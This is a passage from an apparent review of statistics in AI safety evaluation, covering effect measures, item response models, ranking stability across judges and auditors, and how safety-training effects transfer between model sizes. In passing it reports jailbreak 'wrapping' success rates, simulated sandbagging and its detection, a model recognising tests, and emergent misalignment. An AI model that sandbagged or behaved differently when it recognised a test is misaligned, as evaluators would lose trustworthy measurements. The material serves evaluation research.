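If a treatment only prevents failures, H is 1 and the treated failure rate is G times the base rate, so any two models with the same G have the same risk ratio. If a treatment only causes failures, as in Russian roulette, G is 1 and the treated non-failure rate is H times the base non-failure rate. If a treatment does both, neither ratio stays constant, and the effect can change direction between models even if G and H are the same. With G = 0.35 and H = 0.9, for example, the system prompt in the first example would still cut failures from 40% to 20%, but it would raise them from 4% to 11% in the safer model.

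Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so they usually have to assume that it works in only one direction. Evaluators of language models can give the same prompt to the same model under both conditions and count the changes in each direction, though they need several responses per prompt to separate the condition's effect from chance. Howe and colleagues' measure in the study of Qwen2.5, which counts attacks only on questions that the model refused beforehand, estimates 1 − H.

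If wrapping worked like Russian roulette, it would overturn the same share of refusals in every model. But in Pal's results, it overturned 67% of the non-failures in the smallest Qwen model and 11% in the largest, assuming that wrapping never turns a failure into a refusal. This share has a good theoretical justification as a measure of the effect of harmful treatments, but it varies too much between these models to predict one model's result well from another's.

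### Counting failures or non-failures

Huitfeldt and colleagues' reasoning suggests using the risk ratio for treatments that lower the failure rate and the ratio of non-failure rates for those that raise it. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (Shannin and Brumback, 2021) reports that Furuya-Kanamori and Suhail recommend a similar rule, counting whichever outcome becomes less common under treatment, and that Baker and Jackson reached the same conclusion independently.

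Shannin and Brumback don't think there is a strong argument for always preferring that ratio. They recommend reporting both ratios, along with the rates themselves, because the two ratios can lead to opposite conclusions. In their example, an exposure raises the risk of an outcome from 70% to 90% in men and from 20% to 30% in women. Women seem more affected when the risks are compared, because their risk is multiplied by 1.50 and men's by 1.29. But men seem much more affected when the shares without the outcome are compared, because exposure cuts that share to a third in men, from 30% to 10%, and only from 80% to 70% in women.

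The odds ratio and the risk difference don't have this problem, because counting non-failures instead of failures only inverts the odds ratio and changes the sign of the risk difference. In the example, both are larger for men. Shannin and Brumback prove that when the two risk ratios agree about which group is more affected, the odds ratio and risk difference agree with them. If one picks all four rates at random between 0% and 100%, the two risk ratios agree five times out of six.

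The pair of the smallest and largest Qwen models is one of the exceptions. Wrapping multiplies failures by slightly more in the large model, but it removes a much larger share of the small model's non-failures. Reporting only the ratio of failures would hide this disagreement between the two measures, which is obvious from the four failure rates.

### Averages over different prompts

Odds ratios have another disadvantage when a test contains different kinds of prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a test are blatant requests and half are subtle ones, and a treatment multiplies the odds of failure by 9 in both groups:

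| | Control | Treatment | Difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant requests | 10% | 50% | 40 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Subtle requests | 50% | 90% | 40 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| All requests | 30% | 70% | 40 | 2.3 | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 in each group but 5.4 overall, so the overall value is not a weighted average of the group values. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. The gap isn't due to sampling error or to a different mix of prompts in the two conditions. The risk difference and the risk ratio are collapsible, so their overall values are weighted averages of the group values.

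Now suppose a second model has a 30% chance of failing on every prompt, and the treatment again multiplies the odds by 9. Its failure rate rises to 79%, and its overall odds ratio is 9. The two models have the same base rate, and the treatment has the same effect on the odds for every prompt, but someone comparing the overall figures would think the second model was more affected.

Pal calculated the log-odds shifts from overall rates, which combine prompts of different difficulty, and this could explain some of the variation between models. The smallest Qwen model failed on 88.3% of wrapped requests about cybercrime and 54.4% of those about chemical, biological and similar weapons. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the rates were 9.2% and 8.1%. An evaluator can reduce the problem by calculating the shift separately for each kind of prompt, or by fitting a statistical model that gives every prompt its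 own difficulty.

### Models and prompts on one scale

Item response theory provides such a model. Psychologists developed it for exams, where a student's chance of a correct answer depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the question. For failure rates, one can write

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (b − θ)

Here θ is the model's resistance to failure, b is how strongly the prompt induces failure, and a is how sharply the prompt separates resistant models from less resistant ones. When b and θ are equal, the failure rate is 50%.

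If a treatment lowers a model's resistance by an amount d, the log-odds of failure on each prompt rise by a × d, whatever the model's initial resistance. If a is the same for all prompts, the log-odds shift is the same on every prompt and in every model whose resistance falls by d. The log-odds scale is therefore a natural choice if one thinks of a treatment as moving models along a single scale of resistance.

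The formula also follows from a simple picture of how failures happen. Suppose a model fails when the pull of the prompt, plus some random variation, exceeds the model's resistance. Variation with a logistic distribution gives the formula above, while variation with a normal distribution gives a slightly different scale, called probit. The two scales nearly agree at moderate rates but differ more at extreme ones. A treatment that cuts failures from 40% to 20% would cut a 4% rate to about 1.5% on the logistic scale and 1.0% on the probit scale.

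Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a logistic curve to put the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks on one scale. They expect a score to rise roughly in line with capability, except when the benchmark is much too easy or too hard for the model and the score stays near 100% or 0%. A logistic curve joins these parts smoothly. The fitted curves explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The fit shows that one scale can organise scores from very different capability tests, but it does not show that resistance to harmful requests works the same way.

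Some direct evidence comes from safety tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* covers 81 language models and 450 prompts, some harmful and others that only sound dangerous. It fits the Rasch model, a simpler version of the formula with the same a for every prompt, and predicts responses left out of the fit. A randomly chosen correct response had a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time, which is good for a method that uses one number per language model and one per prompt. However, the analysis didn't include any treatments, so it can't show whether a treatment produces the same shift in different language models.

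### Floors and ceilings

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same shift in log-odds changes the failure rate more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. A shift of 0.5 raises a failure rate of 50% to 62%, but a rate of 1% only to 1.6%. A treatment can therefore seem to have almost no effect on a safe model because the test is too easy to show one.

Many safety tests leave little room to see differences because pass rates are already high. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard with results for 81 models. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. A treatment that prevented every failure on these tests could lower the average failure rate by only 6 to 8 points. On the fourth, *HarmBench*,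 the average pass rate was 67%, which left more room to see differences.

Using log-odds doesn't recover information that the test failed to collect. If we treat the two conditions as independent, as Pal does, the standard error of a log-odds shift with n prompts in each condition is

√( 1/(n p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1/(n p₁(1 − p₁)) )

The standard error of a shift in log-odds grows as either rate approaches 0% or 100%. With 400 prompts per condition, a shift from 40% to 60% has a standard error of 0.14, while a shift from 1% to 2.2%, which is the same size in log-odds, has a standard error of about 0.61. Only the first shift is clearly distinguishable from zero.

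When a model never fails in the control condition, its log-odds of failure are minus infinity and the shift has no finite value. Analysts often add a small number to each count to avoid this, but the result can depend heavily on the number they choose. If a model fails on 0 of 400 prompts in the control condition and 10 of 400 with the treatment, adding 0.5 to each count of failures and non-failures gives an odds ratio of about 22. Adding 0.1 gives about 104, so the raw counts are more informative than either ratio.

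A measured base rate of zero is also a bad starting point for predictions. Huitfeldt and colleagues point out that a constant risk ratio or odds ratio implies that a treatment has no effect when the base rate is exactly zero. An evaluator who saw 0 failures in 400 prompts and took the base rate to be zero would therefore predict no failures under any attack. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have about a 13% chance of producing no failures in 400 independent prompts.

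The same problem affects item response models. In Stanford AIMS Lab's analysis of *HarmBench*, one of the 81 models got the same result on every item, so its position on the scale had no limit in one direction. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a similar reason. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

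### When a single scale isn't enough

The argument for a constant log-odds shift assumes that the prompts measure one kind of resistance and that the treatment changes it by the same amount in every model. Recent studies cast doubt on both assumptions.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected results for 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' estimated positions, while three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so a system prompt that made a model refuse more might not make it more truthful. The results also showed a trade-off between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so making a model refuse more or less can improve one score and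 worsen another.

Differences can also appear within one benchmark. Stewart and colleagues found that three scales predicted models' results on *HarmBench* much better than a single scale did. The scales correspond to direct requests, requests with a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Copyright requests are probably different because they also test memory. Separating direct requests from those with a longer context still improved predictions slightly after Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items.

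Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had similar overall positions on the scale. On 13 of 398 items, the two developers' models still differed more than chance would explain. When the models were matched separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. Much of the apparent difference between the developers may therefore have come from combining different behaviours in one score. This isn't conclusive, because the study included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and matching on narrower scores can hide real differences.

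The same change in a model's resistance changes the odds of failure more on some prompts than on others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a varied about tenfold among the prompts within each of eight benchmarks, and they rejected the assumption of equal values for every benchmark. If a treatment lowers a model's resistance by 1, the odds of failure rise about 1.6-fold on a prompt with a = 0.5 and about 7.4-fold on one with a = 2. An overall shift measured on one set of prompts may therefore be wrong for another set, even for the same model.

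When models differ mainly in what they can do, the risk ratio may carry over from one model to another better than the odds ratio. Suppose a treatment lowers a model's inclination to misbehave from 40% to 20%, but the model can carry out the misdeed only a fifth of the time. Its failure rate then falls from 8% to 4%. The risk ratio is still 0.5, because the limit on ability reduces both rates by the same factor, but the odds ratio changes from 0.375 to 0.48.

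Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also simulated sandbagging, where a model deliberately changes its behaviour during a test, by using a system prompt to tell models to be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every request, the median increase in resistance was 1.69, but the largest was 3.94. On a prompt with a = 1 and a failure rate of 40%, these increases would lower the rate to about 11% and 1.3%. So the same kind of instruction can have very different effects on the log-odds scale too.

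Their method can also check whether a treatment acts like a shift along one scale. It flags a model whose passes and failures are unusual for its position, such as one that fails easy items and passes hard ones. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 35% of the runs where an instruction to be cautious applied to every request, and at least 80% of those where the instruction applied only to one kind of harm or after a trigger phrase. A general instruction to be cautious therefore often makes a model look like an ordinary, more resistant one, but this depends on the wording. The method flagged about a fifth of the runs with two of the wordings, and 70% with a third, which gave the model an incentive to be cautious.

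## Does the ranking of models survive when the rates do not?

An evaluator who only wants to rank models doesn't have to choose between risk differences, risk ratios and odds ratios, because on any one test the model with the higher failure rate also has the higher odds and log-odds of failure. A judge's errors can also distort the rates without changing the ranking, as long as they are equally common for every model.

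### Image recognition

The best-known evidence that rankings survive when rates change comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images by the original procedure and ran existing models on them. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same.

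Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the images, rather than to researchers having spent years adapting their models to the old test images. Such adaptation should not have let the drop shrink over time, yet newer and more accurate models lost less than older ones. If this explanation is right, accuracy is very sensitive to unintended changes in the test, while the order of the models is much less so.

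The order also held under larger changes. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image classification tasks and found almost the same ranking. Salaudeen and Hardt trained models from scratch on ImageNot, an alternative dataset. Six well-known methods that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains on ImageNot. This result supports a ranking of training methods, which is a broader claim than a ranking of finished models.

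Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the evidence supports carrying over model rankings, but not error rates, from ImageNet to other image classification tasks. They also report that when experts allowed several correct labels per image, the order of the models stayed largely the same but the gaps between them shrank, so a stable ranking does not guarantee that the size of the differences is stable too.

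Safety tests of language models differ from ImageNet in ways that matter for ranking. Every ImageNet model did the same task, and each image was labeled before the test began. In a safety test, a judge often has to decide what counts as a failure, an auditor may choose what to ask, and the models may have been trained very differently.

### When the test's effect cancels

A simple formula shows when a ranking should hold. Write the result of model m on version t of a test as

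result = overall average + model effect + test effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is how much worse or better model m does than other models across all versions of the test. The test effect is how much harder version t is for every model. The interaction is whatever is specific to model m on version t. Subtracting one model's result from another's on the same version removes the overall average and the test effect, but leaves the interactions and the noise.

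The order is then right if the gap between the model effects outweighs the interactions and noise. Suppose the interactions are independent between models and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the test is so large that noise doesn't matter. If the true gap between two models is 10 points, a randomly chosen version of the test will rank them correctly about 99% of the time. If the gap is 2 points, that falls to about 68%. A test that ranks a varied group of models well can therefore still rank close competitors poorly.

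Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used this approach to study tests of agents. These tests measure ability, not safety, but the mathematics is the same. They define the reliability of a ranking as

reliability = variance between models / (variance between models + variance that can change their order)

A reliability of 1 means the measured order reflects only lasting differences. Across nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems (a model together with a particular harness) and between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models regardless of harness. A leaderboard that reliably ranks complete systems can therefore be a poor guide to which model is better.

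Adding tasks did little to fix this. Even with infinitely many tasks of the same kind, the reliability of the model rankings would rise by at most about 0.10, and on one web-browsing benchmark it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks average out noise and the peculiarities of single tasks, but not the advantage a model gets from a harness that happens to suit it. Hardy and colleagues also found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which supports comparing models by rank rather than by absolute score, even where the rankings are unreliable.

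### Relative scores in Petri

Anthropic's advice to read Petri's scores relative to each other follows from the same reasoning. Suppose 10 of the 111 scenarios are designed to elicit deception, and one model deceives in 30% of those and another in 15%. If neither deceives in the other scenarios, their overall rates are 2.7% and 1.35%. Adding 111 more scenarios in which neither deceives would halve both rates without changing the order or the ratio.

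The comparison would fail if the added scenarios unexpectedly led one model to deceive. It could also fail if the test works differently for different models, and the pilot had some problems of this kind. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family, which is one reason it averaged over 25 combinations of auditor and judge. Two of the 14 models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, often formatted tool calls incorrectly, which made their results harder to interpret. Anthropic also expected some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores to be slightly too low because the model recognised tests. These problems matter most for close comparisons, such as Sonnet 4.5 against GPT-5, which roughly tied for the best results.

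### SimpleAudit

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to establish when such a comparison can be trusted. Their tool, SimpleAudit, is for organisations, such as a Norwegian public agency, that must choose between models without a suitable benchmark. As in Petri, an auditor talks with the target (the model under test) and a judge rates the result, here from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The score is the average rating rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so higher is safer.

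Gautam and colleagues had no correct answers to check against, so they set three requirements. The tool should distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, its scores should depend more on the target than on the auditor or judge, and repeated runs should agree. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each in its normal version and in a version altered internally to remove refusals. They used eight Norwegian scenarios and ran each combination of target, auditor and judge ten times.

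They measured the first requirement by AUROC. Here, that is the chance that a randomly chosen run of the normal model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With judges and auditors of 35 or 122 billion parameters, AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 at every target size. This is a fairly easy test, since removing refusals is a drastic change. Two models that an agency might seriously consider would usually be much more alike.

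For the second requirement, they calculated how much of the variation in scores each component explained, after setting aside what the others explained. The shares, which needn't add up to 1, were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Among the normal models alone, they were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69. The target still came first, but its confidence interval overlapped slightly with the auditor's. The figures for normal models are more relevant to an agency that would never consider a model without refusals.

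In the third result, the score from a single run of the normal models was typically 8.3 points away from the average of all ten runs, while an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. But those nine runs were part of the ten, so the two averages were bound to be close. If the runs are independent, the 8.3 points imply that a ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points from the score that unlimited runs would give. These distances are for single scenarios. Averaging over eight scenarios would reduce the 2.8 points to about 1 if the scenarios' errors are unrelated.

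### Judges and auditors

The central claim in the study is that disagreement between judges mostly cancels when one subtracts one model's score from another's, while the effect of the auditor doesn't. Invented scores show the difference:

| | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge and auditor | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Stricter judge | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Stronger auditor | 35 | 30 | 5 |

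The stricter judge takes 10 points off both models' scores. The stronger auditor makes both models fail most of the time, which nearly erases the difference between them. Gautam and colleagues saw this when they used GPT-5 as the auditor and the safe models' scores fell into a narrow band. A very strong auditor is useful for finding failures but bad for ranking models, so they recommend an auditor whose ability suits the models being compared.

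The evidence about judges is more indirect. The two larger local judges often differed from GPT-5 on the exact rating, but usually by only one step. Of the cases GPT-5 rated serious, they rated about 10% as minor or acceptable, compared with 4% when GPT-5 judged the same transcripts again. The smallest judge did so for 44%, which is too many for its comparisons to be of much use.

Gautam and colleagues didn't measure how much of the disagreement between judges was a difference in strictness that applied equally to all models, which cancels when models are compared, and how much was disagreement about the order of the models. The variance shares can't settle this either, because the statistical model behind them adds one effect each for the target, the auditor and the judge. Auditor and judge effects of that form would cancel in a comparison of two targets. The ones that would survive are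 interactions with the target, which the statistical model leaves out.

The AUROC results are better evidence about the auditor. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, replacing the 35-billion-parameter auditor with the 122-billion one lowered AUROC at all three target sizes, in one case from 0.97 to 0.89. With ten runs per group, each of these drops could be due to chance, but all three are in the direction the explanation predicts.

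They also applied the same three checks to Petri. Its score for generally concerning behaviour passed all three, with an AUROC above 0.99 for reliable judges and auditors. Some of its other scores failed because they measured something unrelated to safety or picked up a behaviour that never occurred. Anthropic's statement that relative values are generally informative therefore holds for only some of Petri's scores.

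### A Norwegian procurement case

Gautam and colleagues then compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, as a Norwegian agency might. They used 36 scenarios about healthcare, public services, safety and language, again with ten runs each. The table gives Borealis's result minus Gemma's, in percentage points. A critical failure is a failure with the worst rating.

| Size (parameters) | Score | Rate of critical failures |
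|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| 4 billion | +14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12 billion | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| 27 billion | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis has the higher score and fewer critical failures at every size. The score gap at 1 billion parameters is within the variation between runs. For the larger models, the reported variation implies a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference between two ten-run averages, so the other score gaps are probably real for these 36 scenarios.

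The ranking is less clear in the language category, where the two families had nearly equal scores but Borealis had more critical failures at three of the four sizes, by 2.5 to 3.8 points. An agency that mainly worries about severe failures in language tasks might prefer Gemma, even though Borealis ranks higher overall. Differences of this size, on only some of the 36 scenarios, could easily be due to chance. Still, they show how a ranking can depend on the category and the measure of risk even when the judge, auditor and scenarios stay the same.

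### Changing the judge's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) more directly tested the claim that judges disagree mainly about level. Six models each answered the 400 requests in *HarmBench*, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response under 12 sets of instructions that were worded differently but used the same definition of harm.

| Model | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
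|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek's failure rate nearly tripled without any change in its responses. The rankings were much more stable. Zhang compared them with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The average was 0.89, so the rankings from two sets of instructions typically differed on fewer than one of the 15 pairs.

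The sizes of the gaps between models changed with the judge's instructions, though. DeepSeek's failure rate was 10.1 points above GPT-4.1's under one set of instructions and 32.3 points above it under another. If the instructions had made the judge equally strict or lenient with every model, this gap would have stayed the same. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where it is often debatable whether a response reproduces protected text. The failure rate on these requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The wording of the instructions probably has the most effect on models that often give debatable responses.

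The order was also unreliable for close pairs. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and checked whether any two sets of instructions ranked a pair differently. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places in 83.6% of the samples, and Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 67.9%. Only DeepSeek's position, as the least safe model, was reliable. Zhang also describes MiniMax as reliably the safest, but it swapped places with GPT-4.1 in 51.5% of the samples.

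When Zhang used three different models as judges, the average tau fell to 0.74, which means about two pairs of models were in the opposite order. The judges also received different instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the instructions. Other studies that compared judges had mixed results. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), which tested models on harmful requests in Bengali, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the same 15,822 responses. They found overall failure rates of 53.6% and 50.0%, respectively, and ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98).

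*ProactBench* (2026), which tests helpfulness rather than safety, found lower rank correlations between pairs of judges (0.64 to 0.89). Its judges agreed only moderately on single responses (kappa 0.35 to 0.46). Rankings can agree better than single verdicts because a judge's mistakes partly average out over many responses, as long as they don't favour particular models. One judge swapped two mid-ranked models, but the top model stayed first.

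### Ambiguous responses

A ranking can also depend on how the evaluator treats responses that are neither harmful nor a clear refusal. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five test suites on 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. On four of the suites, a harmful response scored 0, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a safe one 1. Small models often produce irrelevant or incoherent text, so ambiguous responses were very common.

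Invented results for two models show why this matters:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10% | 30% |
| Ambiguous | 80% | 10% |
| Safe | 10% | 60% |
| Average score (higher is safer) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate, all responses | 10% | 30% |
| Failure rate, ambiguous responses left out | 50% | 33% |

F looks safer than E by the average score and when the evaluator leaves out ambiguous responses, but E has the lower overall failure rate. Shaik and colleagues found that the rankings of real models changed substantially between reasonable ways of handling ambiguity, even though the responses were the same.

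The rankings also varied between suites. Gemma 2 2B did well on three of the five, while Llama 3.2 led on a fourth. A low rank sometimes had nothing to do with safety. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test of social bias because it often wrote words such as "Okay" instead of choosing an option.

### Rankings across safety benchmarks

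In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether model rankings carry over between safety benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then calculated how well the rankings agreed for each remaining pair.

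Benchmarks of the same ability tended to rank the models similarly, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between benchmarks varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. A model's rank on one refusal benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank on another. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

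Two benchmarks tended to rank models more similarly when they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free text with a judge. This effect was about twice as strong as the effect of testing the same concept. For example, one multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-text answers.

In one case, refusing harmful requests traded off against answering harmless ones, so models that ranked near the top on one tended to rank near the bottom on the other. Both rankings can be correct. Anyone ranking models by overall safety would have to decide how much each kind of failure counts.

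Desai and colleagues don't take weak correlations as proof that the benchmarks are bad. Their categories are broad, and "refusal" or "bias" may cover several largely unrelated behaviours. If so, each ranking could be right about the specific behaviour its benchmark tests, but it would be a mistake to present any of them as a ranking by refusal in general.

This also limits what an evaluator can gain by combining tests. Hardy and colleagues estimated that spreading the same number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. Averaging helps when the benchmarks share a common component. Safety benchmarks seem to share much less, so the average could depend mainly on which ones the evaluator included.

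### Equal rates, different failures

Models with the same rate can fail on different cases. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on two difficult multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

These figures include questions that both models got wrong in different ways, so they overstate how often only one model was right. They are still lower than they would be if the models' errors were unrelated. In that case, two models that are each right 70% of the time would differ in correctness on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of questions. The strong models therefore share many, but far from all, of their mistakes.

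Yang and Wang wrote mainly about researchers who use language models to label data, but their argument applies equally to judges. In a simulation, the true effect of a drug on the log-odds of an adverse event was 1.0. A labeller that was 85% accurate and made mistakes at random produced an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers that were each about 94% accurate, but missed more events in one group of patients than in the other, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. Similarly, when two models are compared, a fairly accurate judge whose mistakes depend on which model it is judging could distort the comparison more than a less accurate judge whose mistakes are random.

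For failure rates, different errors mean that a tie on one set of prompts may not be a tie on another. Suppose model G fails on 18% of medical prompts and 2% of financial ones, and model H on 4% and 16%. Their overall failure rates depend on the mix:

| Share of medical prompts | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

A hospital should choose H and a bank should choose G, even though a test with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt would show no difference between the models. The ranking stays the same for every mix of prompts only when one model has the lower failure rate on both kinds.

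## Does an effect found in one model hold in another?

Researchers usually test a new training method or system prompt on one or two models and hope that the result applies to others. An effect can carry over to another model in direction and rough size, in direction only, or not at all. The direction is enough for choosing between two training methods, but predicting how far a method will lower another model's failure rate also requires the size.

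### Training choices that carried over to larger models

Developers can't afford to train a large model on every collection of text they might use, so they try the options on small models first. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) checked how often this leads to the right choice. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 data recipes that differed in sources and filtering. They used three random seeds for each combination, with each seed setting the model's starting values and the order of the training text.

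DataDecide compared 25 training-data recipes, a total of 300 pairs, by training models of several sizes on each and scoring them on ten multiple-choice tests. In about 80% of pairs, the recipe that scored higher at 150 million parameters also scored higher at 1 billion, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The order was reversed in the other 60 or so pairs. Training a 150-million-parameter model took only about 2% of the compute needed for a 1-billion-parameter model, because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size (0.15² = 0.0225).

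At 1 billion parameters, accuracy could vary by as much as 2 points between seeds. Which of two similar recipes scores higher therefore depends partly on chance, so no method could have got every pair right.

The success rate also depended on the test. On ARC Easy, which has simple science questions, results from even very small models identified the better recipe fairly reliably. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, no size below the target did much better than guessing. Magnusson and colleagues often got better predictions by recording how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. That probability can rise before the model starts choosing the correct answer. On several tests, this measure predicted the better recipe more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the compute.

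They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several sizes to predict each recipe's absolute accuracy at 1 billion parameters. For the same compute, none picked the better recipe more often than ranking the recipes at one small size. These are tests of ability, though, and the increase from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is only about sevenfold.

The effects of safety training can also carry over from one model to another. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. The agents developed each method on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using about half an hour of training per attempt. Chen and his co-authors then applied one of the leading methods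 for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For all ten failures, the larger model kept the gain on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The treated models also did better than the untreated ones in almost all the Petri audits, at both sizes. Chen and colleagues describe the gains as preserved, which implies that their rough size held as well as their direction.

The agents tried many methods for each failure, so the best score on the small model partly reflects luck. That luck wouldn't carry over to a different model, so the result on the larger models is more convincing. The agents also had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. When they worked on only one, the improvement didn't generalise. But the larger models had at most about 35 billion parameters, and nobody tested whether the gains would persist after extensive further training.

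During the search, the agents' score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. If a benchmark reports the share of cases without a failure, that is

share closed = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ = 1 − risk ratio

Halving the failure rate closes half the gap to zero failures, whether the rate starts at 40% or 4%. Anyone who expects a method to close the same share of the gap in another model is therefore assuming that the risk ratio is the same in both models.

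### A treatment tuned to one size

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested one method on models of three sizes and got a different result at each size. The method addresses emergent misalignment, a side effect of narrow fine-tuning in which a model trained on bad advice in a few areas can start to misbehave in unrelated ones.

To prevent this, O'Brien and colleagues first train the model on synthetic documents about a special mode, marked by an invented token, in which AI systems may behave badly. They then fine-tune it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that places it in this mode, and test it without the token. If the method works, the model treats the bad advice as part of the special mode and behaves normally outside it.

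The table compares this with the same fine-tuning without the documents. All three models belong to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family.

| Parameters | Risky advice | Other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | no consistent benefit | no consistent benefit |
| 120 billion | fell from 49% to 21% | fell from 41% to 17% |
| 550 billion | little change | clear reduction |

The method may seem to need a model of a particular size only because O'Brien and colleagues chose the amount and type of documents by experimenting on the 120-billion-parameter model. These settings matter a lot even at that size. In a separate series of runs, the rate of risky advice was 26% with 300 million tokens of documents and 38% with 1.8 billion. If the best amount is different for a 30-billion-parameter model, the method could fail there only because the settings were wrong.

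The experiment shows that a developer can't expect settings from one model size to give the same benefit at another. It doesn't show whether the method could work at 30 billion parameters, because O'Brien and colleagues didn't tune that model in the same way. For a fair comparison, each size would need the same amount of tuning.

The explanation for the effect didn't fully hold across models either. At 120 billion parameters, documents about misbehaviour generally helped more than documents about a harmless special mode, such as one in which the AI turns every conversation to baking. At 550 billion, both kinds of document helped about equally.

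The step from 120 to 550 billion parameters is a factor of 4.6, close to the largest step in the study by Chen and colleagues, so the relative change in size can't fully explain why their methods carried over better. One possible reason is that most of their methods trained the model directly on better behaviour. Inoculation works only if the model connects the documents with its later training, which may make inoculation more sensitive to the settings.

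### Harm that grows with size

The harm from narrow fine-tuning also differs between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on code with security flaws and one on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutrally worded sentences, such as one about being betrayed by a friend, and a judge rated the alignment of each completion from 0 to 10. The effect is the secure-code copy's average rating minus the insecure-code copy's, which excludes any harm that comes from fine-tuning on code in general.

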